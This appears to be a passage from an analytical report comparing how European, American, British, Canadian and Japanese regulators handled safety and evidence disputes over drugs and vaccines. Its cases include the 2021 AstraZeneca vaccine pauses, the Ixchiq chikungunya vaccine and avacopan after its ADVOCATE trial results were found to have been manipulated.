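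The Commission had already faced a similar problem with buflomedil, an older drug that people sometimes overdosed on. France suspended it in 2011, and that May, 23 of the 29 members of the EMA's committee voted to suspend it across the EU. The Commission sent the case back, asking for evidence that the drug was harmful in normal use and not only in deliberate overdoses. Lechat noted that upcoming legislation would let regulators remove a drug because of harm from misuse. By 2013, then, the agencies could have given the off-label use of Diane-35 more weight, but 26 of the 27 voting countries did not think it justified a suspension.

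Critics also suspected that the process favoured compromise. Each review left its drug on sale under tighter conditions, an outcome between France's position and no change. According to Medical Xpress' *Acne pill benefits outweigh blood clot risk* (2013), Bayer said the restrictions on Diane-35 matched its own proposals and that there was no new evidence against the drug. Prescrire said pioglitazone did more harm than good, and accused the EMA of keeping it on the market and refusing to release the data it held.

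The EMA argued that suspending pioglitazone would harm patients who had no adequate alternative. The votes also give little support to the idea of a bargain. A majority of 26 to one had no need to offer France anything, and the EMA's committee voted to suspend drugs it thought had no useful place, such as rosiglitazone and buflomedil. A narrower authorisation is also to be expected when a drug helps some patients and harms others. But both decisions depended on doctors following the new instructions, and the committees had reason to doubt that many would.

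Countries can also learn from one another's different choices. Pholcodine, a cough medicine, can make people allergic to the muscle relaxants that anaesthetists use in surgery. France asked for a European review of the drug in January 2011, arguing mainly that allergic reactions to those relaxants had fallen in Norway and Sweden after pholcodine left their markets. France could make that comparison only because some countries had stopped using the drug while others had continued.

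## The AstraZeneca Covid-19 and Ixchiq chikungunya vaccines: one risk, different local benefits

The EU settled its disputes over pioglitazone and Diane-35 by treating each drug as having one benefit-risk balance for the whole Union. That is harder to defend for a vaccine, because a vaccine protects only people who would otherwise have caught the disease, and their number can differ tenfold between two countries, or between winter and summer in the same country. Since the benefit varies with the epidemic and the side effects don't, two regulators can accept the same estimate of harm and reasonably make opposite decisions.

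AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine came close to this in 2021. It caused rare and sometimes fatal blood clots, and Denmark and Norway stopped using it while most of Europe kept it for older people. The United States suspended Ixchiq, the chikungunya vaccine, in 2025 and the EU did not, but differences in local disease explain less of that split. Only 16 days before the suspension, the FDA had decided to keep the vaccine on sale.

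### The pauses of March 2021

On 7 March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's vaccine after a nurse died of a clotting disorder. On 11 March Denmark paused the vaccine altogether, and Norway and Iceland did the same within hours. Ireland and the Netherlands followed on 14 March. Germany stopped on 15 March, and France, Italy and Spain announced pauses later that day. Belgium and Britain kept using the vaccine.

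Some of these countries had evidence of their own. Germany's vaccine regulator had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it expected about one. Several of the patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination is unusual and hard to explain by chance.

Italy seems to have copied other countries. Nicola Magrini, the head of its medicines agency, told *La Repubblica* that the decision was political, made because Germany, France and other countries had stopped using the vaccine. The timing of the pauses elsewhere also suggests imitation, though governments could have reacted separately to the same reports. A health minister who kept using a vaccine that neighbouring countries had stopped would have been blamed for the next death after vaccination, while few people would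 have linked a Covid death to a pause.

The EMA reported on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. It found no increase in blood clots overall but could not rule out a link to the rare kind with low platelets. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day. On 7 April the EMA concluded that these rare clots were a very rare side effect. Most of the reported cases were in women under 60, but the agency set no age limit.

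National governments set their own limits instead. France had already restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany to those 60 and over, and Sweden to those 65 and over. Britain advised people under 30 to take a different vaccine, and in May raised that age to 40. Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme on 14 April, and Norway did the same on 12 May.

The EU had ended the disagreement over Diane-35 with a decision, but it could not do the same here because the countries had changed only their own vaccination campaigns, which EU law leaves to governments. They had not changed the vaccine's marketing authorisation.

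### How many infections make a vaccine worthwhile

Suppose a vaccine causes one serious clot per 100,000 people in some age group. To judge whether it prevents more harm than it causes, a regulator needs three numbers: the share of the group that would catch the disease over a given period (i), the share of infections that lead to intensive care admission (s), and the share of those admissions that the vaccine prevents (e). The vaccine then prevents 100,000 × i × s × e admissions per 100,000 people.

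In an illustrative example with round numbers, one in 2,000 infections among young adults leads to intensive care, and a vaccine prevents 80% of these admissions but causes one clot per 100,000 people vaccinated. If 10% of the group would be infected over the next few months, the vaccine prevents four admissions for each clot. If only 1% would be infected, it prevents 0.4, so it causes more clots than it prevents admissions. The two are equal at an infection rate of 2.5%. For older people, if one infection in 100 leads to intensive care, they are equal at about 0.13%, so the vaccine is worth giving even when very little virus is circulating.

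The Winton Centre, a University of Cambridge group that studies how to communicate risk, made this comparison for Britain with real data. Its charts, which the British authorities presented on 7 April, covered 16 weeks at three levels of infection. The vaccine prevented more intensive-care admissions than it caused serious clots in every age group shown, except among people in their twenties at the lowest level of infection, where clots slightly outnumbered prevented admissions. Later that month the EMA published similar charts for the EU and left each country to apply its own infection rate.

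These comparisons are between the AstraZeneca vaccine and no vaccine. By April, Denmark could give people a different vaccine a few weeks later, so the AstraZeneca vaccine's only added benefit was preventing infections during the wait. The Danish Health Authority gave similar reasons, saying that the epidemic was under control, most of the people at greatest risk had already been vaccinated, and other vaccines were on the way. Its director, Søren Brostrøm, said he would not have hesitated to use the vaccine if Denmark had been in the middle of a severe outbreak with hospitals under pressure. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health argued that, with so little Covid in Norway, younger people were more likely to die from the vaccine than from the disease.

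However, Denmark and Britain started from different estimates of harm. Danish officials put the risk of the clotting disorder at about one in 40,000, while British officials in early April put it at about one in 250,000. Part of this sixfold gap probably reflects who had received the vaccine. Denmark had given much of its supply to health and care workers, many of them women of working age, while Britain had started with the elderly. Britain's later decision to raise its age limit suggests that its first estimate was too low for younger adults. Local infection rates gave Denmark a good reason to be stricter than Britain, but its higher estimate of the risk also contributed.

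### What the pauses did to confidence

In a YouGov poll taken around the time of the pauses, more than half of respondents in France, Germany and Spain called AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, a much larger share than in February. In Britain about three-quarters still called it safe.

News of the deaths would have frightened people even without the pauses. Britons heard the same news and stayed calm, which suggests that the pauses added to the fear elsewhere, but they also had reasons to favour a vaccine developed at Oxford that millions of them had already taken. France and Germany had also given people reason to doubt the vaccine by first withholding it from older people, for lack of trial data on that age group, and then reserving it for them within weeks.

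Pausing one vaccine does not necessarily damage trust in vaccination generally. In *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*, Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard (2021) found that Danes were about as willing to be vaccinated against Covid after Denmark paused the AstraZeneca vaccine as they were before. Denmark could offer other vaccines, and Danes trust their health authorities more than most Europeans do, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

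Some governments outside Europe also delayed the vaccine. Thailand, which was already using a Chinese vaccine, postponed the start of AstraZeneca's on 12 March but began four days later. The pauses did more damage in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had no other vaccine. The country had received 1.7 million doses through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines. It put off its campaign because of the European pauses, started in April, and then gave back about 1.3 million doses that it could not use before they expired. Public mistrust and poor roads would have slowed the campaign in any case, but the delay also did more harm in Congo than in Europe, where another vaccine was available.

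### Ixchiq: almost the same steps until August 2025

Chikungunya causes fever and severe joint pain, which can last for months or years, but it seldom kills. EMA's *Assessment report* (2025) on Ixchiq gives death rates from about 0.04% of cases on the French island of La Réunion in 2025 to 0.35% in an earlier Brazilian outbreak.

Ixchiq contains a live, weakened strain of the chikungunya virus. Its maker, the French company Valneva, obtained approval in the United States in November 2023 and in the EU in June 2024 by showing that vaccinated people produced antibodies. No trial had shown that the vaccine prevented illness, because outbreaks were too short and unpredictable to run one. The safety data came from 3,610 adults, only 346 of whom were 65 or over. By the rule of three, an injury that none of those 346 people suffered could still occur in as many as one in 115 older people.

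Until 2025 most people who received Ixchiq were travellers. Then a large outbreak reached La Réunion, and on 7 April the French authorities began a vaccination campaign there, starting with people over 65 who had chronic illnesses. Within three weeks Valneva reported two serious adverse events to the EMA, both in men of 84, one of whom died. France then stopped vaccinating people aged 65 and over.

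The table shows what followed in Europe and the United States, with dates from EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025), the FDA (2025) and Prasad's memorandum in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*.

| Date in 2025 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 May | EMA committee bars use in people aged 65 and over during a review | FDA and CDC recommend a pause in people aged 60 and over |
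| July | EMA committees recommend lifting the age restriction | FDA analysts find more harm than benefit for travellers |
| 6 August | | FDA lifts the pause and limits the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure |
| 22 August | | FDA suspends the licence |
| 12 September | European Commission makes the EMA's recommendation binding | |

The American pause came two days after the European one, but in April advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had already urged caution in people over 65 because of six serious cases among American travellers. On 6 August the European and American regulators still held similar positions. Both allowed vaccination at any adult age and told doctors to keep it for people with a real chance of infection. The FDA went somewhat further by advising most American travellers against it.

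The agencies also reviewed largely the same patients. In data up to 25 May, the EMA counted 28 serious cases and three deaths, against an estimated 37,900 doses given. Prasad, the director of the FDA's biologics centre, counted 32 serious cases and the same three deaths by 15 August. His memorandum gives the total number of doses as 53,394, but its figures for each age group add up to 51,394.

The three men who died were between 77 and 88 years old and had several chronic illnesses. The EMA's assessors thought the vaccine had probably caused one death, from brain inflammation, because laboratories found the vaccine strain in the man's blood and in the fluid around his brain and spinal cord. The other two died of pneumonia after inhaling food or fluid, and the assessors considered a link to the vaccine possible.

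Prasad wrote that five patients had tested positive for the vaccine strain, "making causality for these reports nearly certain". That overstates the evidence for most of them. In early trials, healthy adults had the vaccine virus in their blood for up to two weeks, peaking on the third day, so a positive blood test soon after vaccination is expected. A positive test does help rule out a natural infection, which was a serious possibility during an outbreak. But only the man who died of brain inflammation had the vaccine strain in his spinal fluid, where it should not have been.

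### The FDA's calculation

In July the FDA's analysts compared the hospital admissions that Ixchiq would prevent with the serious harms it would cause, per 100,000 doses. They assumed that travellers were visiting a place with an outbreak like La Réunion's and that the vaccine was 97% effective and did not wear off during the trip. The first two columns of figures in the table come from that analysis. The last column converts the rates of reported cases in their memorandum, one in 4,708 people under 65 and one in 738 older people, to rates per 100,000.

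| Traveller | Admissions prevented | Serious harms assumed | Serious harms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12–64, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 12–64, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 65 and over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| Aged 65 and over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

With the harms the analysts assumed, the vaccine does more harm than good in all four rows. With the harms doctors had reported, it does more good than harm on six-month trips in both age groups. Its benefits equal its harms on a trip of about three months for younger travellers and just under four months for older ones. It still does more harm than good on the short trips most tourists take.

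Prasad did not explain where the assumed rates came from. They may allow for cases that doctors failed to report, and Prasad rightly said that underreporting is common. But the allowance would have to multiply the reported rate by 23 in younger people and by less than two in older people. The assumed rates also imply that the vaccine is about twice as dangerous for the young as for the old, although 25 of the 32 serious cases were in people aged 65 and over.

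The reported rates are also only a starting point. If doctors reported only half of the serious cases, the balance for six-month trips would again be unfavourable for the older group and roughly even for the younger one. But the vaccine did not cause every reported case. Using World Health Organization criteria, the EMA's assessors found six of their 28 cases consistent with harm from the vaccine and could not decide on 15. The FDA also compared unlike outcomes, since only 21 of its 32 serious cases involved a hospital stay, and it left out long-lasting joint pain, the main reason to fear chikungunya.

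The assumption of 97% effectiveness favoured the vaccine, as Prasad pointed out. That figure is based on antibody responses, and the true protection could be much lower. At the reported rates of harm, Ixchiq would have to be about 50% effective in younger people and 60% effective in older ones for its benefits to match its harms on a six-month trip. Prasad wrote that when FDA staff assumed effectiveness of between 25% and 90%, they generally found that the vaccine would do more harm than good, even in a year-long epidemic. If those calculations used the same assumed harms, they have the same weakness.

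The case for suspension was stronger than this arithmetic suggests. Few Americans spend months in the middle of an outbreak, a second chikungunya vaccine was on the market, and Valneva had not yet shown that Ixchiq prevented illness. For an ordinary American tourist, even a small risk of brain inflammation outweighed the benefit. But on 6 August the FDA had already advised most such tourists against the vaccine. The suspension also took it away from the few people with long or heavy exposure, for whom the balance of risk and benefit was much closer.

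### Did four new reports justify the suspension?

On 14 August Prasad's office asked for an updated search. It found the four serious cases reported since the data cut-off for the August label, all of them from outside the United States. Prasad argued that these and the earlier cases showed that the vaccine was unsafe, and he used the centre's power to suspend its licence immediately.

The four reports added little new evidence, so the American and European decisions still count as a split on essentially the same evidence. A woman of 70 had fever and joint pain, and a man of 82 had aches and weakness. A man of 72 with a previous brief interruption of blood flow to the brain developed dizziness and numbness 23 days after vaccination, but the FDA's own reviewers did not consider this a chikungunya-like illness. Valneva replied that all four cases resembled earlier ones, according to CIDRAP's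 *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*.

Prasad relied mainly on the fourth patient, a 55-year-old man with high blood pressure who developed fever, headache and sensitivity to light, possibly from meningitis or encephalitis. He was recovering by 20 August, and the report included no test result for the virus. Prasad thought the case confirmed that serious reactions could occur at any age. But the FDA already had six reports of serious cases in people under 65 when it approved the new label, and five of them involved chikungunya-like illness. The EMA also had six such cases in its main analysis, and wrote in July that it could not exclude serious reactions in younger adults with other illnesses.

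The FDA's analysts had already completed the unfavourable calculation in July, and the memorandum supporting the 6 August label cited it. The agency had therefore seen the calculation and almost all of the cases when it decided to keep Ixchiq on sale.

However, the person in charge had changed. On 4 August staff briefed George Tidmarsh, then acting director of the centre, about the new label. Prasad signed the suspension on 22 August. A change of judgement at the top fits the record better than four reports do as an explanation for the suspension, though Tidmarsh might have made the same decision. The FDA's surveillance and new-drugs offices had likewise given opposite advice on rosiglitazone from the same data.

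Europe's response also suggests that the new reports were not decisive. Three weeks after the American suspension, the European Commission confirmed the EMA's recommendation instead of pausing to ask the agency for another review. Ixchiq therefore counts as a split on substantially the same evidence. The FDA gave the four reports as its reason, but they were probably not its main one.

### Why the EMA kept the vaccine

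The EMA made no numerical comparison of its own. Valneva had submitted a model of the vaccine's net benefit, but the safety committee found too many problems in the model's data and assumptions to use it. The committee asked Valneva for a new model within a year, covering five situations that ranged from travellers visiting a high-risk area to people living for ten years where the disease is common.

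In the meantime the committee compared risks and benefits by age. Older people had most of the serious reactions, but they were also the most likely to become gravely ill with chikungunya and so had the most to gain from the vaccine. The committee could not find a pattern of illnesses that predicted who would react badly, so it decided against barring a whole age group and told doctors to weigh each patient's risks. That asks a lot of doctors, since the committee itself had been unable to weigh the risks and benefits for any group of patients. In 2010 the EMA had refused to leave the use of rosiglitazone to doctors' judgement under similar uncertainty.

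The best argument for the EMA's position is that some people in the EU live where chikungunya spreads. La Réunion is part of France, and France's overseas territories had confirmed more than 44,000 cases by late April 2025. The FDA had calculated benefits only for travellers.

Two models that the EMA cited gave very different estimates of how many deaths Ixchiq would prevent, depending on the size of the outbreak. Pérez-Estigarribia and colleagues (2025) used data from a large epidemic in Paraguay and estimated that 2.2 million doses would have prevented 73 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 doses. Ribeiro dos Santos and colleagues (2025) used worldwide infection data and estimated 0.34 per 100,000, about a tenth as many. The vaccine probably caused one death among some 51,400 doses, or 1.9 per 100,000. On these numbers, Ixchiq would prevent more deaths than it caused in an epidemic like Paraguay's,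 but fewer where the virus circulates at ordinary levels.

That comparison is very uncertain. The rate is based on a single death and could be anywhere from 0.05 to 11 per 100,000. The people who received Ixchiq were probably older and sicker than those in the models, and both models assumed a level of protection that no trial had measured. Still, the comparison shows that an agency responsible for an island during an epidemic and an agency responsible mainly for tourists could disagree without either being wrong.

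Halting vaccination of people aged 65 and over on La Réunion also slowed research into how well the vaccine worked. French researchers were comparing vaccinated people on the island with people who had refused the vaccine, and the halt made it hard to enroll enough participants.

### From the US exit to the British revocation

In the United States the case ended without a final ruling. Prasad had planned to follow the suspension with a formal proposal to withdraw the approval. Before that happened, the FDA also blocked further trials, pending an investigation of a new serious case abroad. The patient was a younger adult who had received Ixchiq and two other vaccines together, and nobody had established which of them, if any, was responsible (epocrates, *Chikungunya vaccine to be withdrawn from U.S. market amid new safety concerns*, 2026). On 19 January 2026 Valneva gave up both its licence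 application and its permission to run trials (Valneva, 2026), so the FDA never had to defend its assumed rates of harm against a challenge from the company.

The EU kept the vaccine but tightened its use. In March 2026 the EMA's safety committee reviewed a case of meningitis in a healthy young adult and added a warning that serious reactions could occur in such people (EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026)). This partly supported Prasad's claim that the danger was not confined to the old and sick. On 25 June the EMA recommended limiting Ixchiq to people aged 12 and over "at high risk of acquiring chikungunya infection" (EMA's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation)* (2026)). The FDA had adopted a similar position on 6 August 2025 and abandoned it 16 days later.

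Britain had left the EU's system, so the MHRA made its own decisions on Ixchiq. It approved the vaccine in February 2025 and barred it for people aged 65 and over in June, just as it went on sale. The MHRA kept that restriction after the EU lifted its own, then replaced it with a permanent one in February 2026, described in its *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*. Doctors were told not to give the vaccine to anyone aged 60 or over, or to anyone with high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Travellers had to have it at least 30 days before leaving, so that any reaction would happen while they were still near a British hospital. The agency said the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks for most people.

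Eight months later the MHRA revoked the authorisation. Its notice of 20 October, *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026), said that the benefits for UK travellers no longer outweighed the risks and mentioned serious reactions in people with no known illness. Valneva (2026) disagreed with the decision, saying it rested on safety data already known. The company did not appeal, because it had sold little of the vaccine to British travellers and had none left on the market in the UK.

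Britain had good local reasons to be stricter than the EU. *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers*, advice from the government's vaccine committee (JCVI), notes that nobody was catching chikungunya in the UK and that travellers could take Vimkunya, which contains no live virus. Vimkunya's protection may fade sooner. In its trials, the share of people aged 12 to 64 with enough antibodies fell from 98% after three weeks to 86% after six months, whereas 97% of Ixchiq recipients still had enough after two years. The trials used different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Lasting protection matters more to residents of La Réunion than to people visiting for a fortnight.

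Those reasons explain why Britain and the EU could differ, but not why the MHRA changed its mind. In February, Britain also had no local transmission, and Vimkunya was already available. The meningitis case in a healthy young adult may have prompted the change, because the February restrictions had depended on identifying people at risk by age and medical history. The MHRA's notice includes no calculation that would settle why it changed its position.

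Evidence from countries where the disease is common may eventually do so. By October 2026 people around the world had received about 187,000 doses, more than three times as many as when the FDA acted. Over 61,000 of the recipients were Brazilians aged 18 to 59 in a pilot campaign. Valneva said the campaign had revealed no new safety problem. The company still held authorisations in Brazil, Canada and the EU.

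## Avacopan in 2026: one discredited trial, five timetables

By December 2026, doctors could no longer start new patients on avacopan (Tavneos) in the European Union, Britain or Canada, but they still could in the United States and Japan. The pattern resembles the split over Ixchiq, but the FDA's drug centre had wanted avacopan off the market since January, months before any other regulator announced a conclusion. Americans could still get the drug mainly because Amgen, which owns the US rights, refused to withdraw it. Japan's regulators had acted on the drug's danger to the liver but had not announced a conclusion about whether it worked.

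### What the ADVOCATE trial tested

Avacopan is used to treat granulomatosis with polyangiitis and microscopic polyangiitis, two rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels, often in the kidneys or lungs. Doctors usually treat them with rituximab or cyclophosphamide, which suppress the immune system, and with steroids such as prednisone. Long-term steroid use can cause serious infections, diabetes and brittle bones, and doctors hoped avacopan would let patients take fewer steroids. It blocks the receptor through which a protein called C5a primes white blood cells to attack the vessels.

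The approvals of 2021 and 2022 rested on one trial, ADVOCATE, run by the drug's developer, ChemoCentryx, which Amgen bought in 2022. All 331 patients received rituximab or cyclophosphamide. Half also took avacopan for 52 weeks, and the other half took prednisone for 20 weeks in decreasing doses. Patients counted as in remission if they had no active disease and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. A committee that did not know which drug each patient was taking judged this at weeks 26 and 52. Patients in remission both times, with no relapse in between, counted as in sustained remission.

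ChemoCentryx first planned to show only that avacopan was not much worse than prednisone at week 52. The FDA told the company in 2016 that it would not consider approval unless avacopan did better. The FDA seems to have had good reason, because by week 52 the control group had been off the trial's prednisone for about 32 weeks, so a drug that only matched that group's results might have had no effect.

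### Nine patients judged again

The FDA described what happened to the results in its April 2026 Federal Register notice, using emails and other records supplied by Amgen. A contractor checked and locked the trial's database on 5 November 2019, and a few people at ChemoCentryx could then see who had taken which drug. Three days later the company's chief medical officer received the main results. The p-value for sustained remission was 0.1025, above the trial's limit of 0.05. This means that if the two treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 10% of the time.

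The chief medical officer asked the head of biostatistics to verify the figure, writing, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." The contractor rechecked the data and found no mistakes. The two executives then searched for patients with no active disease whom the committee had judged not to be in remission, mostly because of steroid use or missing data. They picked nine, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. Before sending the cases back, they had a consultant calculate the effect of reclassifying five of the six avacopan patients as in sustained remission, which would make the result statistically significant.

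The committee's chairman judged the nine cases again without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and reclassified five of the avacopan patients as being in sustained remission. ChemoCentryx locked the database a second time on 20 November, and the p-value was now 0.0132.

Those five patients were about 3% of the avacopan group. Judging them blind could not remove the bias, which came from choosing whose cases to reopen. If a committee wrongly fails 3% of the patients in each group and wrongly passes another 3%, the errors roughly cancel out. Correcting only the wrongly failed patients on the new drug then raises its success rate by three percentage points, even though every correction is right. ChemoCentryx's search was one-sided in the same way, since it could not find patients whom the committee had wrongly passed. The three prednisone patients could not have changed the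 result at week 52 either, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too many steroids.

Amgen confirmed the main facts in August 2025 but maintained that the changes had corrected real errors. This appears to be true for one patient, whose remission status had been entered wrongly. Another change is harder to defend, because the chief medical officer had listed the patient as a non-responder before seeing which treatments patients had received, and changed position only afterwards.

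ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA about the first analysis. In December 2020 the agency asked when the company had unblinded the data, and the company mentioned only the second lock. FDA staff learned of the first analysis from an expert witness's report, filed in a shareholders' lawsuit in May 2025. The omission mattered because approval had been a close decision. The FDA's 18 outside advisers had split, and its primary review team had recommended against approval. The division director who supported it had relied partly on the trial's safeguards against bias and, according to the FDA, would not have done so with the full facts.

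On 29 June 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its paper on the trial. Two of the academic authors had asked it to, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*.

### Liver injuries, mostly in Japan

Regulators knew when they approved avacopan that it could harm the liver, but the injuries turned out worse than they expected. In reports up to October 2024, the FDA found 76 cases of liver injury that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Fifty-four of the patients went to hospital and eight died. Biopsies confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome in seven patients. Most of the cases came from Japan (MedCity News, 2026).

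By 21 May 2026, the number of deaths Japanese doctors had reported among patients with liver damage had risen to 20, according to *Investigation Results on Avacopan* (2026) from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA). Amgen compared the 20 deaths with the more than 8,500 Japanese patients treated, which gives about one death per 425 patients. The true rate of reported deaths must be lower, because the deaths go back to the drug's launch in June 2022, while the estimate of 8,503 patients covers only the year to January 2026. The health ministry (MHLW) considered a causal link reasonably possible in two of the 20 deaths and could not tell in the other 18, according to its *Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Safety Information No. 430* (2026).

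Amgen knew of no deaths from serious liver injury among more than 8,000 American patients, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen's Tavneos, facing liver injury scrutiny, gets label update in Japan* (2026). If avacopan killed one patient in 425, about 19 of them would have died. At one in 4,250, the rate implied by the two likelier Japanese cases, about two would have died, and the chance of seeing no deaths would be 15%. The lack of known American deaths is therefore weak evidence that Americans are safer. Amgen's review of 71 studies of patients in ordinary care is better evidence, because it found more liver injury in the Japanese groups than elsewhere.

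Serious liver injury is not very rare. Amgen's safety database recorded about 31 serious liver events per 1,000 patient-years. In ten of the 71 studies, which together followed 1,239 patients, 7% had serious liver toxicity. Some of the difference is probably due to cases nobody reported to Amgen, though the studies may also have defined a serious case differently.

### Five regulators, five timetables

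The table gives the main dates for each regulator. All are in 2026 unless marked.

| Territory | First step over the trial data | Conclusion about the trial | New patients stopped | Supply to existing patients ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 January: FDA asks Amgen to withdraw the drug | 27 April: FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | No date | No date |
| European Union | 29 January: EMA review begins | 25 June: EMA committee recommends revocation | 25 June (advice), 4 August (binding decision) | No separate period stated |
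| United Kingdom | Start of review unclear | 1 September: MHRA announces its decision | 1 September | 1 March 2027 |
| Canada | By 7 July: Health Canada requests more evidence | November: Health Canada announces removal | November | 22 May 2027 |
| Japan | May: ministry orders a report on effectiveness | None announced | No date | No date |

On 28 January Amgen refused the FDA's request to withdraw Tavneos (avacopan), according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos*. On 1 June the company asked for a hearing, and the FDA evidently gave it an extra month to file its evidence. The Commissioner had apparently not ruled on the hearing request by early December. The FDA has no permanent Commissioner, and on 1 December Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected that to last for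 the rest of President Trump's term.

The European Commission requested the review under Article 20, as it had for pioglitazone. According to EMA's *Tavneos* (2026), the agency's committee found that ChemoCentryx had breached good clinical practice and that the data it submitted were "incorrect and misleading". The committee considered that no other data could make up for this, because no other reliable randomised trial had tested whether the drug worked.

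British specialists heard nothing from their own regulator, the MHRA, for months. On 1 May, Robson, McAdoo and colleagues (2026), in *UKIVAS Statement on Avacopan*, said they knew of no MHRA statement and advised doctors to monitor every patient's blood closely. The MHRA later agreed with the EMA that the trial could no longer show that avacopan worked. Health Canada first asked for more evidence, then found it insufficient, according to its *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*.

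Japan's response differed because it began with the deaths. On 15 May Kissei, the company that sells avacopan there, asked doctors to temporarily stop starting new patients on it. Six days later the ministry had Kissei send doctors a "blue letter", one grade below the yellow letter the ministry uses for emergencies. The letter told them to test patients' livers every two weeks for the first three months and every four weeks for the next three, and the new label specified which results meant stopping the drug. The ministry also said that doctors could prescribe avacopan to new patients again, and Kissei dropped its request less than a week after making it.

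The ministry dealt with the trial separately. It ordered Kissei to report on the concerns about effectiveness by 21 July, according to headlines listed with Pharma Japan's *Kissei Discussing Japan Response after EU Panel Recommends Pulling Tavneos Approval*. In September a member of a ministry panel called the blue letter "too slow". The ministry seems not to have ruled on the approval by early December.

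### Amgen's defence

Amgen paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which had earlier re-examined the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone, to reassess ADVOCATE's main outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. At week 26, 68.1% of patients on avacopan and 67.1% of those on prednisone were in remission. At week 52, 61.4% of the avacopan group and 52.4% of the prednisone group were in sustained remission. After adjustment, the difference at week 52 was 9.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 19.9).

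Amgen acknowledged that this did not show avacopan to be better at week 52, but argued that patients had done at least as well with far fewer steroids. Median steroid use was 81% lower in the avacopan group, an attractive result for people who have spent years on prednisone. However, the trial was set up to produce a large difference, since it gave only the control group a course of prednisone. ADVOCATE had no third group that took neither drug, so it could not show whether avacopan made it safe to do without that course.

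The FDA had rejected any new analysis in advance. It argued that each further attempt increases the risk of a false positive, and that new judges might know the earlier results. The first argument carries less weight against the Duke review than the FDA suggested, because the review did not produce a positive result at week 52 and supported the original finding that the trial had narrowly failed.

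Avacopan may still work, even though the trial narrowly failed. The Duke review's best estimate is that the drug puts about one extra patient in ten into sustained remission, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to two in ten. Regulators could not prove that avacopan does nothing, but the law in each territory puts the burden of proof on the company, and ADVOCATE no longer meets it.

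Amgen's other evidence is weaker. In 12 studies of ordinary care, 93% of patients were in remission after a year, but patients on avacopan normally take rituximab or cyclophosphamide too, and the figure does not separate the drugs' effects. Amgen also compared patients who added avacopan to standard treatment with patients who did not. The relapse rate was 19% lower with avacopan, but the confidence interval (0.59–1.13) includes no effect. In August, Wexler's *AAV add-on therapy cuts steroid use, doesn't boost kidney health* described an apparently independent study of patients with severe kidney disease. Those who added avacopan to rituximab cut their steroids faster, but their kidneys did no better.

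A randomised trial might have settled the question. The FDA had required a further study when it approved the drug, mainly to assess safety but also to measure effectiveness. That study had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients, according to the most recent annual report.

The FDA also argued that if it left avacopan on sale, other companies would have a reason to deceive the agency, keep selling their drugs and hope for a better result later. This is a sound reason for strictness, but strictness can harm patients who did nothing wrong. The other regulators' published reasons do not depend on this argument. The EMA, the MHRA and Health Canada all decided that the evidence of benefit was too weak.

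### Which regulators disagreed, and which were slow?

Four of the five regulators reached the same conclusion about ADVOCATE, if the conclusion of the FDA's drug centre counts as the American one. They also had much the same evidence, because the FDA published its detailed account in April. Europe and the United States differ mostly in enforcement.

Amgen confirmed the facts to the FDA on 22 August 2025, and 147 days later the agency asked it to withdraw avacopan. The EMA's committee started later and also took 147 days, from the start of its review to its recommendation. But the European Commission made that recommendation binding within 40 days, while avacopan was still on sale in the United States 46 weeks after the FDA's request.

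Amgen did not agree in January to withdraw avacopan, so the FDA had to offer a hearing before it could remove the drug. If Amgen had agreed, as Warner-Lambert did with troglitazone on the evening the FDA asked, the United States would have been the first of the five to remove it. The government's emergency power was a poor fit because the FDA's formal grounds were a lack of proof of benefit and untrue statements, and it had not called the liver injuries an imminent hazard.

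Procedure accounts for only part of the American delay, because the hearing rules did not require the FDA to wait from August 2025 until April 2026 to publish its proposal. The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug voluntarily on 16 January, and Amgen refused within two weeks, but the agency did not open formal proceedings until 27 April, 101 days after its request.

If the FDA is right, delay harms patients. At the rate in Amgen's own database, every 1,000 people taking avacopan from the European decision in August to early December would have about ten serious liver events. If the drug works, some of those people would also avoid relapses or the side effects of steroids. The hearing would let Amgen argue publicly that it does work. If the Commissioner accepted Amgen's case, the American delay would become a real split with Europe.

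Japan is harder to classify. It still allowed new patients to start the drug in May, but so did every other regulator, and none had judged the liver injuries alone serious enough to remove it. Japan's July safety bulletin did not mention the manipulation of the trial. The ministry was still waiting for a report from Kissei, which was poorly placed to write one. Kissei had licensed avacopan from another company, Vifor, and the developer had not given it the details, 印南 (2026) reported in *血管炎治療薬で多数の死亡例､キッセイ薬品が直面する"ジレンマ* for the business magazine Toyo Keizai. Japan had therefore not yet decided in the summer whether to withdraw the drug. The longer it waits after receiving the report, the more its inaction looks like a decision to keep the drug.

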